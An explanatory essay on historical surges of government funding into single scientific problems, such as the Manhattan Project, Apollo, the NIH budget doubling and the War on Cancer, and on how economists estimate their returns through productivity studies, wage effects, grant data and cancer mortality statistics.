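# Historical Surges of Funding into a Single Scientific Problem and Their Returns

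## What a funding surge is and how its returns are measured

A funding surge is a several-fold rise, within a few years, in the money spent on one scientific problem. Governments have paid for most of the famous ones. The United States built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project between 1942 and 1946, and landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969 through the Apollo program. It declared a "war on cancer" in 1971, sharply raised spending on energy research after the oil embargo of 1973, began sequencing the human genome with other countries in 1990, and paid companies to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines quickly in 2020. Research on HIV since the 1980s and the campaign against malaria since 2000 are also funding surges, and private foundations have helped pay for the malaria campaign. Some of these surges reached their goal within a few years, while others spent as much or more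 and did not. The reasons for that difference are relevant to any proposal for a new surge.

A budget that grows steadily by 7 per cent a year doubles in about a decade, which gives laboratories time to train people and build equipment. A surge packs a larger rise into two or three years and is usually temporary. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) contrast the slow upward drift of US budgets for health science and basic research with the urgency that drove military and space research in the Cold War. They also note that increases in public research spending tend to reverse within a decade.

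Surges often differ from ordinary research funding in purpose too. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) points out that peacetime policy mostly funds research that private firms would neglect, while crisis research seeks a technical solution to a specific problem and has to rely on existing basic knowledge. Its main example, the US wartime research office, worked on radar, penicillin, malaria drugs and dozens of other problems at once, so it fits the definition of a surge only when each problem is considered separately.

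### What surges have cost

In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the Congressional Research Service (2009), the research arm of the US Congress, converted the costs of three of the programmes to 2008 dollars to remove the effect of inflation. It also compared each programme's peak-year spending with federal spending and with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced.

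| Programme | Fiscal years | Total cost, billions of 2008 dollars | Average per year, billions | Peak-year share of federal spending | Peak-year share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | 22 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | 98 | 7 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, peak years | 1975–1980 | 40 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, whole period | 1974–2008 | 118 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

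Energy research received the most money of the three efforts, $118 billion in total, but most of that was ordinary funding spread over decades. The surge lasted from 1975 to 1980 and totaled $40 billion, while funding in the other 29 years averaged about $2.7 billion a year. As a share of the economy, energy research funding at its peak was a quarter of that for the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program.

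The figures also depend on which costs are counted. The $98 billion for Apollo corresponds to $19.4 billion in the dollars of the time, which includes the first studies for the programme but excludes Skylab, the space station that followed, and the joint flight with the Soviet Union in 1975. Another figure from NASA, the US space agency, is $25.4 billion, almost a third higher, with no explanation of how the agency calculated it. A surge's cost may also be unknown at the start. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, roughly fifteen times as much. Other cases are harder to fit into such a table. The War on Cancer has no agreed end date, and many governments and foundations fund the work on malaria.

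### Five kinds of return

The most obvious return on a funding surge is reaching its goal. The Manhattan Project tested a working bomb in July 1945, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. But reaching the goal does not show how much the surge contributed, since a normal budget might have produced the same result later. The time saved is the gap between the actual date and that later one. For a weapon in wartime or a vaccine in a pandemic, saving time may be nearly the entire reason for spending so fast.

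A programme that misses its goal can still produce knowledge, in the form of papers, patents, data and trained scientists. Where the results reach patients or consumers, economists can count the lives or money saved. Health economists have well-developed methods for this, such as the quality-adjusted life year, which weights each added year of life by the person's health during that year.

The last kind is the spillover, a benefit that reaches people, firms or fields other than those funded. Fieldhouse and Mertens report figures from a study of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Within 15 years of approval, about 7 per cent of grants had led to a patent that directly acknowledged the grant, while about 33 per cent were linked to a patent indirectly, because the patent cited research the grant had supported. Counting only the grant holders'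 own inventions would miss most of these links.

A programme can produce one of these returns without the others. Apollo reached its goal, though nobody expected it to save lives. A medical programme may teach biologists a great deal without changing the death rate.

### Average and marginal returns

The average return of a programme is its total benefit divided by its total cost. The marginal return is the extra benefit from the last unit of money added. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and brings benefits worth $30 billion, for an average return of $3 per dollar spent. If the first $5 billion would have secured $28 billion of those benefits, the second $5 billion brought only $2 billion and lost money. Someone deciding whether to enlarge the programme needs to know the marginal return, but published estimates are mostly of average returns.

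The best-known recent estimate of the returns to public research comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They identified large changes in the budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. Clancy's review of this literature, *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, counts 218 such changes, each a rise of more than 5 per cent or a cut of more than 2.5 per cent in a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens read the documents behind each change to exclude those that responded to the state of the economy, then tracked productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital cannot explain.

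For research outside defence, a 1 per cent increase in the government's accumulated stock of research raised productivity by about 0.2 per cent after eight to fifteen years. Part of that gain came from schools, roads and other public works that expanded over the same period. After subtracting that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate an elasticity (the percentage change in output when an input rises by 1 per cent) of about 0.11. The research stock is worth about 6 per cent of GDP, and dividing 0.11 by 0.06 gives roughly 1.8, so one more dollar of research stock adds about $1.80 to output each year, before accounting for the value the stock loses with age. Their methods give returns of 140 to 210 per cent. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* estimated 150 to 300 per cent. Even the lower range is far above the 12.4 per cent that the Congressional Budget Office estimates for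 public infrastructure and the 55 per cent that another group of economists found for private research.

This figure supports the case for surges less than it appears to. It is marginal, in that it describes one more dollar, but that dollar goes into the whole stock of public research, across health, space, physics and energy, and the estimate averages over some seventy years. A surge puts many times the usual money into one part of that stock all at once.

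The estimated return equals the elasticity multiplied by output and divided by the research stock, so it falls as the stock grows. If the stock grew tenfold and the elasticity stayed at 0.11, output would rise by about 29 per cent, and the return on the next dollar would drop from about 180 per cent to about 24 per cent. Research is also officially estimated to lose around 16 per cent of its value each year, which would reduce that return to about 8 per cent. Nobody has observed a change that large, and the return in one field might be higher or lower than the overall return. Still, a return of 180 per cent on today's stock is compatible with a poor return on the last billion dollars of a surge.

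The timing of funding increases can also distort estimates of their returns. Clancy raises the possibility that governments spend more when a field already looks promising. For example, Americans learned from the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, both that they were behind and that spaceflight was feasible. If governments do tend to spend this way, estimates based on past increases overstate what an increase would bring when a field looks less promising. The Manhattan Project, the surge that advocates cite most, was military research, and Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish whether such research raises or lowers productivity.

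Their study offers slight evidence in favour of surges. Its precision depends heavily on data from the late 1950s and early 1960s, the years of the space race. With NASA's budgets included, their preferred estimate is 171 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 107 to 222. Without NASA, the estimate is 160 per cent, with an interval from 62 to 401. The largest civilian surge on record therefore does not appear to lower the average, though the second interval is too wide to rule that out.

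### The research production function

Economists describe the link between researchers and results with a research production function. The usual form goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who revised earlier growth models because their predictions about the effect of scale did not fit the record of industrial countries:

rate of discovery = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the existing stock of knowledge. The constant δ (delta) sets the general level of productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is below 1, returns diminish because some newcomers repeat what others are doing, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new work. It is positive if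 earlier results make the next ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

If A is fixed and λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers work √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. A problem that would take ten years at the present level of effort would then take about 3.2 years. The total cost would be about 3.2 times the original, because the payroll is ten times as large but lasts 3.2 years instead of ten. This assumes that pay and the quality of recruits stay the same. Other values of λ give quite different times and costs.

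| λ | Speed with ten times the researchers | Time for a ten-year problem | Total cost compared with no surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1 year | the same |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 1.8 years | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 years | 3.2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 5.6 years | 5.6 times |

The same example shows the difference between average and marginal return. If the original group of researchers counts as one crew, going from one crew to ten at λ = 0.5 saves 6.8 years and takes an extra 21.6 crew-years of work, or about 3.2 crew-years for each year saved. Adding the second crew saves 2.9 years, at 1.4 crew-years for each year saved. Adding the tenth saves only two months, at 9.5 crew-years for each year saved. Whether the tenth crew is worth hiring depends on how much harm delay would do. The tenth crew may well be worth it in a war or a pandemic, but if the problem can wait,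 a smaller, longer programme gets the same answer with less work.

Nobody knows λ with confidence for any single problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, reports a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier estimates) that found fairly strong diminishing returns to added research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models how automated researchers might speed up technology, uses λ = 3/4. Estimates of φ conflict. The pooled estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* show only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which suggests a φ somewhat below 1. The values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imply a φ of about −1.4, which means each advance makes the next one considerably harder. Part of the gap may arise because some researchers measure discovery by patents and others by productivity.

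Holding A fixed also assumes that the knowledge needed to solve the problem already exists or that the funded researchers can produce it. If that knowledge has to come from another field, increasing L may not bring a solution any sooner.

### Two weaknesses in the evidence

To say that a surge saved time, one has to know what would have happened without it. Economists can sometimes estimate this counterfactual for small grants. One study compared firms that won energy research awards from the US government with firms that only just missed them, and found that an award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. No similar comparison is possible for the Moon landing, because we cannot observe the United States without Apollo. Mohsin (2026), in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, a research agenda from the Federation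 of American Scientists, rates this among the hardest problems in the field and doubts that anyone can construct a counterfactual for basic science at all. Knowledge also crosses borders, so the comparison would have to include what laboratories in other countries might have discovered in the meantime. Any estimate of the years a surge saved is therefore an expert judgement, and experts can disagree by a decade without either side being demonstrably wrong.

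The other weakness is that people remember successful programmes more than failed ones. Agencies have little incentive to document their failures, as Mohsin observes, and programmes that survive leave fuller records than those that close. Politicians also name new proposals after successes, as in a 2009 bill in the US House of Representatives that called for a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence". They don't name them after failures such as the Airborne Laser, a military project to shoot down missiles with lasers carried on modified Boeing 747s. It cost roughly $5 billion over 16 years before the government shelved it as unworkable in 2012.

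Forgetting failures distorts explanations of success as well as the success rate. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had urgency, a single goal and generous money, but we can safely credit these features with the result only if failed programmes lacked them, and nobody has a full list of the failures to check. It helps to compare the two successes with the War on Cancer, the search for an HIV vaccine and the energy research of the 1970s, since each of those had a great deal of money and fell short of what its sponsors hoped for. But these disappointments were large enough for historians to write about, and the comparison still leaves out the smaller surges that ended quietly.

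## How much extra research extra money buys: scientists, wages and grants

The input to the research production function is the number of researchers, which does not rise in step with the money a government adds in a surge. The money can go toward higher pay for scientists already working on the problem, recruiting scientists from other topics, training students, or buying equipment. Higher pay by itself adds no research, while recruiting scientists from other topics adds research on the problem but reduces it on the topics they leave. Training students increases the total number of researchers, but a surge of two or three years may end before they graduate.

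The importance of equipment varies by field. In biomedical laboratories, a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) repeats an estimate that ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that several governments are building together, will cost between $18 billion and $22 billion. Hiring more physicists cannot replace such a machine. In most fields, though, salaries cost more than equipment, so what the money buys depends largely on the supply of scientists.

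### Higher pay for the same scientists

New scientists cannot be trained at short notice, so when a government pays for more research, employers compete for existing scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households that records occupations and wages. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

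Anyone who treats the whole rise in spending as a rise in research will therefore overstate what the government bought. Goolsbee puts the overstatement at 30 to 50 per cent, so the true effect is between two-thirds and about three-quarters of the usual estimate. He also points out that private firms hire from the same pool of scientists and have to pay the higher wages even if they receive no federal money, so some of them will do less research.

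This example combines the pay effect with diminishing returns. Suppose a programme spends $100 million a year, all of it on salaries, and the government doubles the budget. Pay then rises by 30 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration. Of the extra $100 million, $30 million goes on raises for the original staff and $70 million on newcomers, so the programme employs 54 per cent more researchers (2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.54). If λ, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers, is 0.5, the rate of discovery rises by about 24 per cent (√1.54 ≈ 1.24). Without the pay rise, it would have risen by 41 per cent.

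Doubling the money therefore raises output by about a quarter and the cost of each discovery by about 61 per cent. The gain in output is slightly larger if some of the budget goes on things whose price stays the same. If salaries make up 70 per cent of costs, output rises by about 29 per cent.

Later work on defence research is more favourable to government spending. According to the abstract of *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, quoted in the National Interest's *Note to Trump*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that government funding led firms to spend more on research themselves, and that this extra spending reflected more research jobs as well as higher pay. This is hard to reconcile with Goolsbee's view that firms cut back. The difference may arise partly because an industry can recruit from other industries, while a whole country has to train people or attract them from abroad.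 If higher pay eventually draws in enough students to bring wages back down, the programme in the example ends up with twice its original staff and the full 41 per cent. But a surge has to work mostly in the years before that happens.

### The price of a change of topic

A faster way to enlarge a field is to recruit scientists already trained in something else. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used grant competitions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate what this costs. The NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose on their own initiative, but it also runs targeted competitions, each setting aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children.

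For each competition, Myers measured how closely the stated aims matched a scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that compares the subjects of two documents and gives extra weight to subjects that few documents share. He then looked at who applied. A scientist who enters a competition far from their own field accepts a large change of direction for a chance at the money, so he could infer from the entries how much money makes up for a given amount of change. His model also accounts for the number of rivals a scientist could expect.

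To attract scientists equally, a competition one standard deviation further from their past work had to offer four times the expected funding. One standard deviation is not a large distance. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and an average one would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The average project would need to offer four times the expected funding to be as attractive as the close one.

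An earlier version of the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes, puts the cost of such a step at an extra $1 million a year. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for general readers, estimates that a scientist would want about $4 million to change their work by 30 per cent, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity raised the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

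The change in what scientists studied didn't last either. Myers compared NIH applicants whose equally good proposals had different chances of funding because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the aims of the competition, but both differences faded after four to five years. A funder who wants scientists to stay in a new field probably has to keep paying them.

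These prices may be too high for some surges. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted competitions to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. Scientists may have neglected those subjects because they found them unattractive, and might move to an exciting new problem for less money. The competitions also seem to have attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. Still, the estimates suggest that a surge will recruit first from neighbouring fields and have to pay more to attract scientists from more distant ones. A problem with large neighbouring fields can therefore absorb money faster than an isolated one.

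### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-known peacetime test of a rapid funding increase began in 1998, when Congress set out to double the NIH budget in five years. The budget rose from $13.1 billion to $26.4 billion by 2003, or about 15 per cent a year, though inflation accounted for part of the increase. Laird (2020), in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems*, describes the doubling as a bipartisan attempt to relieve the growing competition for grants. Congress helped pay for it by cutting other research, particularly in space and energy, so part of the increase was money taken from other fields.

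Competition eased only briefly. The NIH funded about one in three research grant applications in the late 1990s, but success rates soon began to fall again, and in the 2010s slightly fewer than one in five applications succeeded. If winners and losers asked for similar sums, and grants kept the same share of the budget, the money scientists requested more than tripled while the money available doubled.

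Part of the squeeze arises because each grant commits the agency to several years of payments. Suppose every grant runs for four years in equal instalments and the budget has been growing by 15 per cent a year. If the budget then stays flat for a year, the only money available for new awards comes from the grants made four years earlier, which have just ended. This is about a third less than the agency gave to new awards the year before. Applicants can therefore face a sudden shortage even though the agency's total spending has not fallen.

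The larger cause, in Laird's view, is the way the United States has funded academic science since the Second World War. Agencies such as the NIH mostly pay for individual projects, which outside scientists judge on merit, instead of giving universities a steady income. Any university can compete, so when budgets rose quickly after the war, many hired research staff and opened doctoral programmes to win a share. They also began to require grants and publications for promotion. The new programmes produced more scientists, who wanted grants and doctoral students of their own. No central body limits how many scientists the universities train. Increases in funding therefore create more demand for grants, which remains when the growth ends.

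The long-run figures fit this account. The number of US universities offering doctorates rose from 89 in 1945 to 425 in 2003, and the number of science and engineering doctorates they awarded rose from 936 in 1945 to 41,342 in 2016. In Statecraft's interview *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, a specialist in the agency's grant rules recalls that around 60 per cent of applications succeeded in the late 1940s and 1950s. Laird notes that by 2014 a National Academies study described a growing number of postdoctoral researchers, the temporary staff who do much of the laboratory work, who were spending increasingly long in these posts, on pay that lagged behind inflation and with a shrinking chance of an academic job.

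It is less clear how much of this the doubling caused. The growth in doctorates covers every science and seven decades. Success rates also fell at the National Science Foundation, which funds most other fields and had no such doubling, from 30–34 per cent in the early 1990s to 22–24 per cent in the 2010s. The fall at the NIH was steeper, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. Congress made the large temporary increase to ease the pressure on applicants, but it gave them no lasting relief.

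### What the extra grants produced

The case for the doubling depends on what the additional money produced, not on whether it made scientists' lives easier. A low success rate means that many people want grants, and the winners may still do very valuable work. Laird himself credits the postwar system with spectacular results, including more than half of all Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine since 1945.

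The NIH's rules make it possible to measure the effect of extra money. Specialists in one kind of science score an application, which then competes for money within an institute that usually covers one group of diseases. One proposal can be funded while an equally good one is rejected because its institute has less to spend. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses these funding differences to compare research areas that received more money with areas that received less, and measures the effect on patenting by drug and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private patents. An NBER summary of the same research, *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), gives 3.1 additional patents in the area that received the money.

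At 2.3 patents per $10 million, the extra $13.3 billion in the 2003 budget would correspond to about 3,000 more private patents for each year of spending. That is a considerable return, but it is also a large extrapolation, because Azoulay and colleagues compared areas within the NIH. If a doubling raises the pay of every biomedical scientist, costs rise in all areas at once, and a comparison between areas will miss most of that increase.

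Li and Agha compared reviewers' scores with later results for more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse led to 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents that built on the work. An agency that uses extra money to fund lower-scored projects can therefore expect somewhat less from each additional grant, but the decline among funded projects is gentle. It could be steeper among the applications that the NIH rejected.

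Economists find a much smaller effect when they compare individual applicants. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied successful and unsuccessful applications to the NIH from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They attribute this to rejected scientists often finding money elsewhere. If so, the figure is a poor measure of the marginal return on the NIH budget as a whole, because a rejected scientist who wins another funder's grant leaves less for somebody else. Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues (2014) studied academic chemists and found that research funding had a strong positive effect on the number of articles, and that the effect was similar across different groups of universities.

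### Larger grants or more of them

A funder with twice the money can support more laboratories or give the same laboratories larger grants. To see how output varies with a researcher's funding, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, matched the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec from 1998 to 2012 with the articles those researchers published from 2000 to 2013. For each field, they estimated the elasticity of output with respect to funding, once for all researchers and once without outliers, the few researchers with an unusually strong influence on the estimate. The table converts these elasticities into the difference in output associated with twice the funding.

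| Field | Elasticity of articles, all researchers | Extra articles with twice the funding | Elasticity without outliers | Extra articles with twice the funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 19% | 0.40 | 32% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 25% | 0.92 | 90% |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 14% | 0.64 | 56% |

All six elasticities are below 1, so returns diminish, but only slightly in the natural sciences and engineering once outliers are removed. In that field, the elasticity for articles among the most cited tenth in their speciality is 1.22, which means that the output of these articles grows faster than funding. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger in health research.

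In health, the 20 best-funded researchers had on average 27 times as much money as their colleagues and published about six times as many articles. In the natural sciences and engineering, the 20 best-funded had 40 times as much and published about five times as many. Mongeon and colleagues found that most of these researchers were older and had heavy administrative duties, and many were deans or heads of department. Some may have lent their names to applications while others did the work. The study cannot separate such explanations from a true effect of money, and Mongeon and colleagues do not claim one. They nonetheless favour giving smaller grants to more people. That advice is harder to follow in a surge, when scientists are in short supply.

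Mongeon and colleagues also cite Nag, Yang, Buccola and Ervin (2013), who studied 720 American bioscientists and found that a 10 per cent larger laboratory budget yields only 7.5 per cent more articles. If the same ratio held for larger changes, doubling a laboratory's budget would bring about 68 per cent more articles. But Nag and colleagues compared different laboratories at one time rather than following the same laboratories as they grew. They also found that publications attract grants just as grants produce publications, which makes the effect of money hard to isolate. The implied elasticity of about 0.75 also differs from λ, because it describes the budget of one laboratory, whereas λ describes all the researchers working on a problem, including those who duplicate each other's work.

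Another weakness of many of these estimates is that they count articles. Scientists whose careers depend on publication have reason to divide one result among several papers, and Sobkowicz argues that the article count has become a target in its own right. He also cites evidence that papers have become much less likely to push their field in a new direction, though other researchers dispute how that was measured. An article count leaves out trained students and medical benefits, and it gives a minor paper the same weight as a major discovery. Li and Agha found that the grants with worse scores led to 7 per cent fewer publications but 19 per cent fewer high-impact ones, a difference that an article count would miss.

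## Whether the science is ready: the War on Cancer

A government can hire all the scientists it needs and still wait decades for a result if nobody understands the problem well enough to say what they should work on. Money speeds research most when scientists know the basic principle and can list the remaining problems, as physicists could for the atomic bomb once they understood fission. New teams can then start on those problems immediately.

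Ten times as many researchers would solve the same ten-year problem, with λ = 0.5, in 3.2 years. Suppose, though, that work cannot begin until somebody makes a discovery in another field, which takes 15 years however many people the programme employs. The surge then shortens the whole effort from 25 years to about 18. A programme that employs ten crews from the start pays for 182 crew-years. One that keeps a single crew until the discovery arrives, then hires the other nine, finishes at the same time but pays for only 47. The example is unfavourable to early hiring, because people hired early might make the discovery themselves or recognise it sooner. But the War on Cancer did begin before biologists had made the discoveries it needed.

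### The promises of 1971

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. *An Economic Evaluation of the War on Cancer* (Sun, Jena and colleagues, 2009) quotes his speech, which called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". A congressional resolution of 1970 had already called for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. When Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, he said that Congress would provide "whatever is necessary, for the conquest of cancer", according to the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the NIH that funds most federal cancer research.

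According to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, the act gave the NCI's director broad authority to plan a national programme. It also let him send his budget request straight to the President. The act paid for 15 new research centres, local cancer control programmes and an international databank, according to The ASCO Post's *The National Cancer Act of 1971*. The NCI's budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $690 million in 1975. Prices rose by about a third over those four years, so real spending slightly more than doubled. In many surges the money later disappears, but the NCI's budget reached $1 billion in 1980 and has exceeded $7 billion in recent years.

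In 1970, doctors had few effective treatments and limited knowledge of cancer biology (American Association for Cancer Research [AACR], 2021). They knew that tobacco smoke, radiation and some chemicals cause cancer, and they could cure some patients with Hodgkin's disease or childhood leukaemia. But they did not know which changes inside a cell make it multiply without limit, so chemists had no target to design a drug against. The NCI mostly tested large numbers of chemicals on mice with leukaemia and kept those that slowed the disease.

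### The search for a cancer virus

The theory that viruses cause human cancer did seem to supply a list of remaining problems. Viruses cause cancer in chickens, mice and cats, and many researchers expected to find similar viruses in people. In 1964 the NCI started a search for leukaemia viruses with $10 million from Congress, and later widened it to other cancers as the Special Virus Cancer Program. The planners drew flow charts that ran from isolating a human virus to producing a vaccine, although nobody had shown that a virus causes leukaemia in people.

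The NCI ran much of the programme through contracts, which faced less outside review than ordinary grants. In 1974 a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder criticised the small circle of contractors who shared the money. It also concluded that scientists had known too little at the start to justify such a narrowly targeted programme. The NCI wound down the programme by the end of the 1970s without having produced a leukaemia vaccine.

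The theory was partly right, since viruses do cause a minority of human cancers, including nearly all cervical cancer. In 1976, a group led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus in San Francisco found that the cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus was an altered copy of a gene that healthy chickens carry. This suggested a more general explanation, that cancer could begin with damage to a cell's own genes, without a virus. Virologists looking for viruses that cause cancer had helped to find this explanation, and their methods later gave AIDS research a head start.

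### Counting the dead

By the mid-1980s, the NCI was reporting better cancer survival. *Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986) compared the competing measures of progress and argued that the country was losing the war on cancer.

| Measure | Years | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 1962–1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–1982 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
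| Deaths per 100,000, adjusted for age | 1962–1982 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +8.7% |
| New cases per 100,000, adjusted for age (white Americans) | 1973–1981 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8.5% |
| Five-year relative survival (white Americans) | 1973–1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +5.1% |

Most of the extra deaths occurred because the population had grown and aged. Dividing deaths by population removes the effect of growth. To remove the effect of ageing, statisticians calculate the death rate in each age group and average these rates, weighting each group by its share of one fixed "standard" population. Any remaining change is due to changes in the risk of dying at a given age.

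The choice of standard population matters when death rates in different age groups move in opposite directions. Suppose the rate among people under 55 falls from 40 to 30 per 100,000, while the rate among older people rises from 800 to 920. If older people make up 20 per cent of the standard population, the adjusted rate rises by 8.3 per cent. If they make up 10 per cent, it rises by only 2.6 per cent. This helps explain why the National Cancer Institute (1997) put the fall in cancer mortality in the early 1990s at 2.6 per cent when its critics put it at 1 per cent. The critics used the 1990 population as their standard, while government statisticians had been using the younger populations of 1940 and 1970.

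Bailar and Smith called 35 years of work on treatment "a qualified failure" and urged a shift towards prevention. Colleagues objected that smoking had obscured a decline in deaths from other cancers. Without lung cancer, the age-adjusted death rate had fallen by 13 per cent since 1950 instead of rising by 8 per cent. Bailar and Smith replied that the comparison should then also exclude cancers of the stomach and cervix, which had declined for reasons that had little to do with treatment. Excluding all three left a death rate of 130.1 in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980, almost no change. This rate is a better test of treatment than the overall rate, but a letter to the journal showed that it had fallen in every age group under 65 and risen among older people.

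Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, extended the count to 1994. The age-adjusted death rate that year was 200.9 per 100,000, 6 per cent higher than in 1970, though it had fallen slightly since peaking in 1991. They gave treatment full credit for halving the death rate from childhood cancers since the 1970s. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993, so even curing them all would barely have lowered the total. Bailar suggested in an interview that two-thirds of the NCI's budget should go to prevention, though he admitted to The Cancer Letter that this was a "rubber number".

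### Why survival rates can mislead

The NCI preferred to measure progress by five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Relative survival, the usual version, compares patients' survival with that of people of the same age and sex in the general population. Both can improve without anyone living longer.

One reason is lead time. If a tumour will kill someone at 70 and doctors find it at 67, the patient dies within five years of diagnosis. If screening finds the same tumour at 64 and treatment does nothing, the patient still dies at 70 but counts as a five-year survivor.

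Screening also finds growths that look like cancer under a microscope but would never have harmed anyone. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients survive five years. If screening adds 400 people with harmless growths, 900 of 1,400 survive, and the survival rate rises from 50 to 64 per cent even though the same 500 people die. Bailar and Gornik suspected that this had happened with prostate cancer. Recorded cases per 100,000 people doubled from 65.6 in 1974 to 131.8 in 1990 as a new blood test spread, with no visible effect on deaths. In trials of lung cancer screening, more cancers were found in the screened groups, they were found earlier, and survival was better, but overall mortality hardly differed.

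Death rates avoid both problems, since a death counts the same no matter when doctors found the tumour. But they are a flawed test of research because they mix the effect of better treatment with changes in how many people get cancer.

### The replies

Defenders of the programme argued that its critics had judged it too soon. Many patients who died of cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed and first treated between 1972 and 1975, before the new money could have changed anything. Doctors began giving chemotherapy after breast surgery in the mid-1970s but did not use it widely until the 1980s, and half of breast cancer patients lived at least seven years anyway. This argument is a good answer to the 1982 figures but a weaker one to the 1994 figures, although by 1994 a drug that chemists began work on in 1972 and that took 15 years to develop would have been on sale for only seven years.

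The decline that Bailar and Gornik had barely detected then continued. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) found that by 2006 the cancer death rate was 21 per cent below its peak among men and 12 per cent below its peak among women. Both rates were lower than in 1970.

Cutler (2008), in *Are We Finally Winning the War on Cancer?*, accepted much of the sceptics' account of the early years. Age-adjusted mortality rose by 8 per cent between 1971 and 1990, twice the rise of the previous two decades. Between 1990 and 2004 it fell by 13 per cent, which added half a year to life expectancy at birth. Medical Xpress' *Drop in cancer deaths tied primarily to gains in behavior and screening* (2008) reports that he credited most of this fall to changes in behaviour and to screening, with treatment making a smaller contribution. His findings give some support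 to the sceptics' case for prevention.

*An economic evaluation of the war on cancer* (Lakdawalla, Sun and colleagues, 2010) makes the strongest economic case for treatment. It estimated that the life expectancy of cancer patients rose by about four years between 1988 and 2000, which added 23 million years of life. It valued those years at $1.9 trillion, using a model of how much income people would give up for better odds of survival. In their working paper, Sun and colleagues counted all cancer research spending from 1970 but only the benefits from 1988 onwards, to allow for the time drugs take to develop, and still found a net gain to patients of about $1.5 trillion. About 80 per cent of the survival gain came from better treatment and the rest from earlier detection.

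These estimates rely on survival after diagnosis, which has known biases. Sun and colleagues tested for lead time by assuming that tumours take up to three years to pass from one stage to the next, and their conclusions held. But that test does not account for harmless cancers. If screening adds them to the early-stage group, average survival at that stage rises, and the method counts the rise as better treatment. This may have happened here, because life expectancy rose by 3.9 years for all cancers together but by less for each of the five types studied separately, ranging from about half a year for pancreatic cancer to 3.6 years for breast cancer. The rest of the gain must have come from other cancers, including prostate cancer, or from a changing mix of patients. The drug company Genentech also helped pay for the study. However, the method also understates the gains in one respect, because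 it leaves out everyone whom prevention saved from getting cancer.

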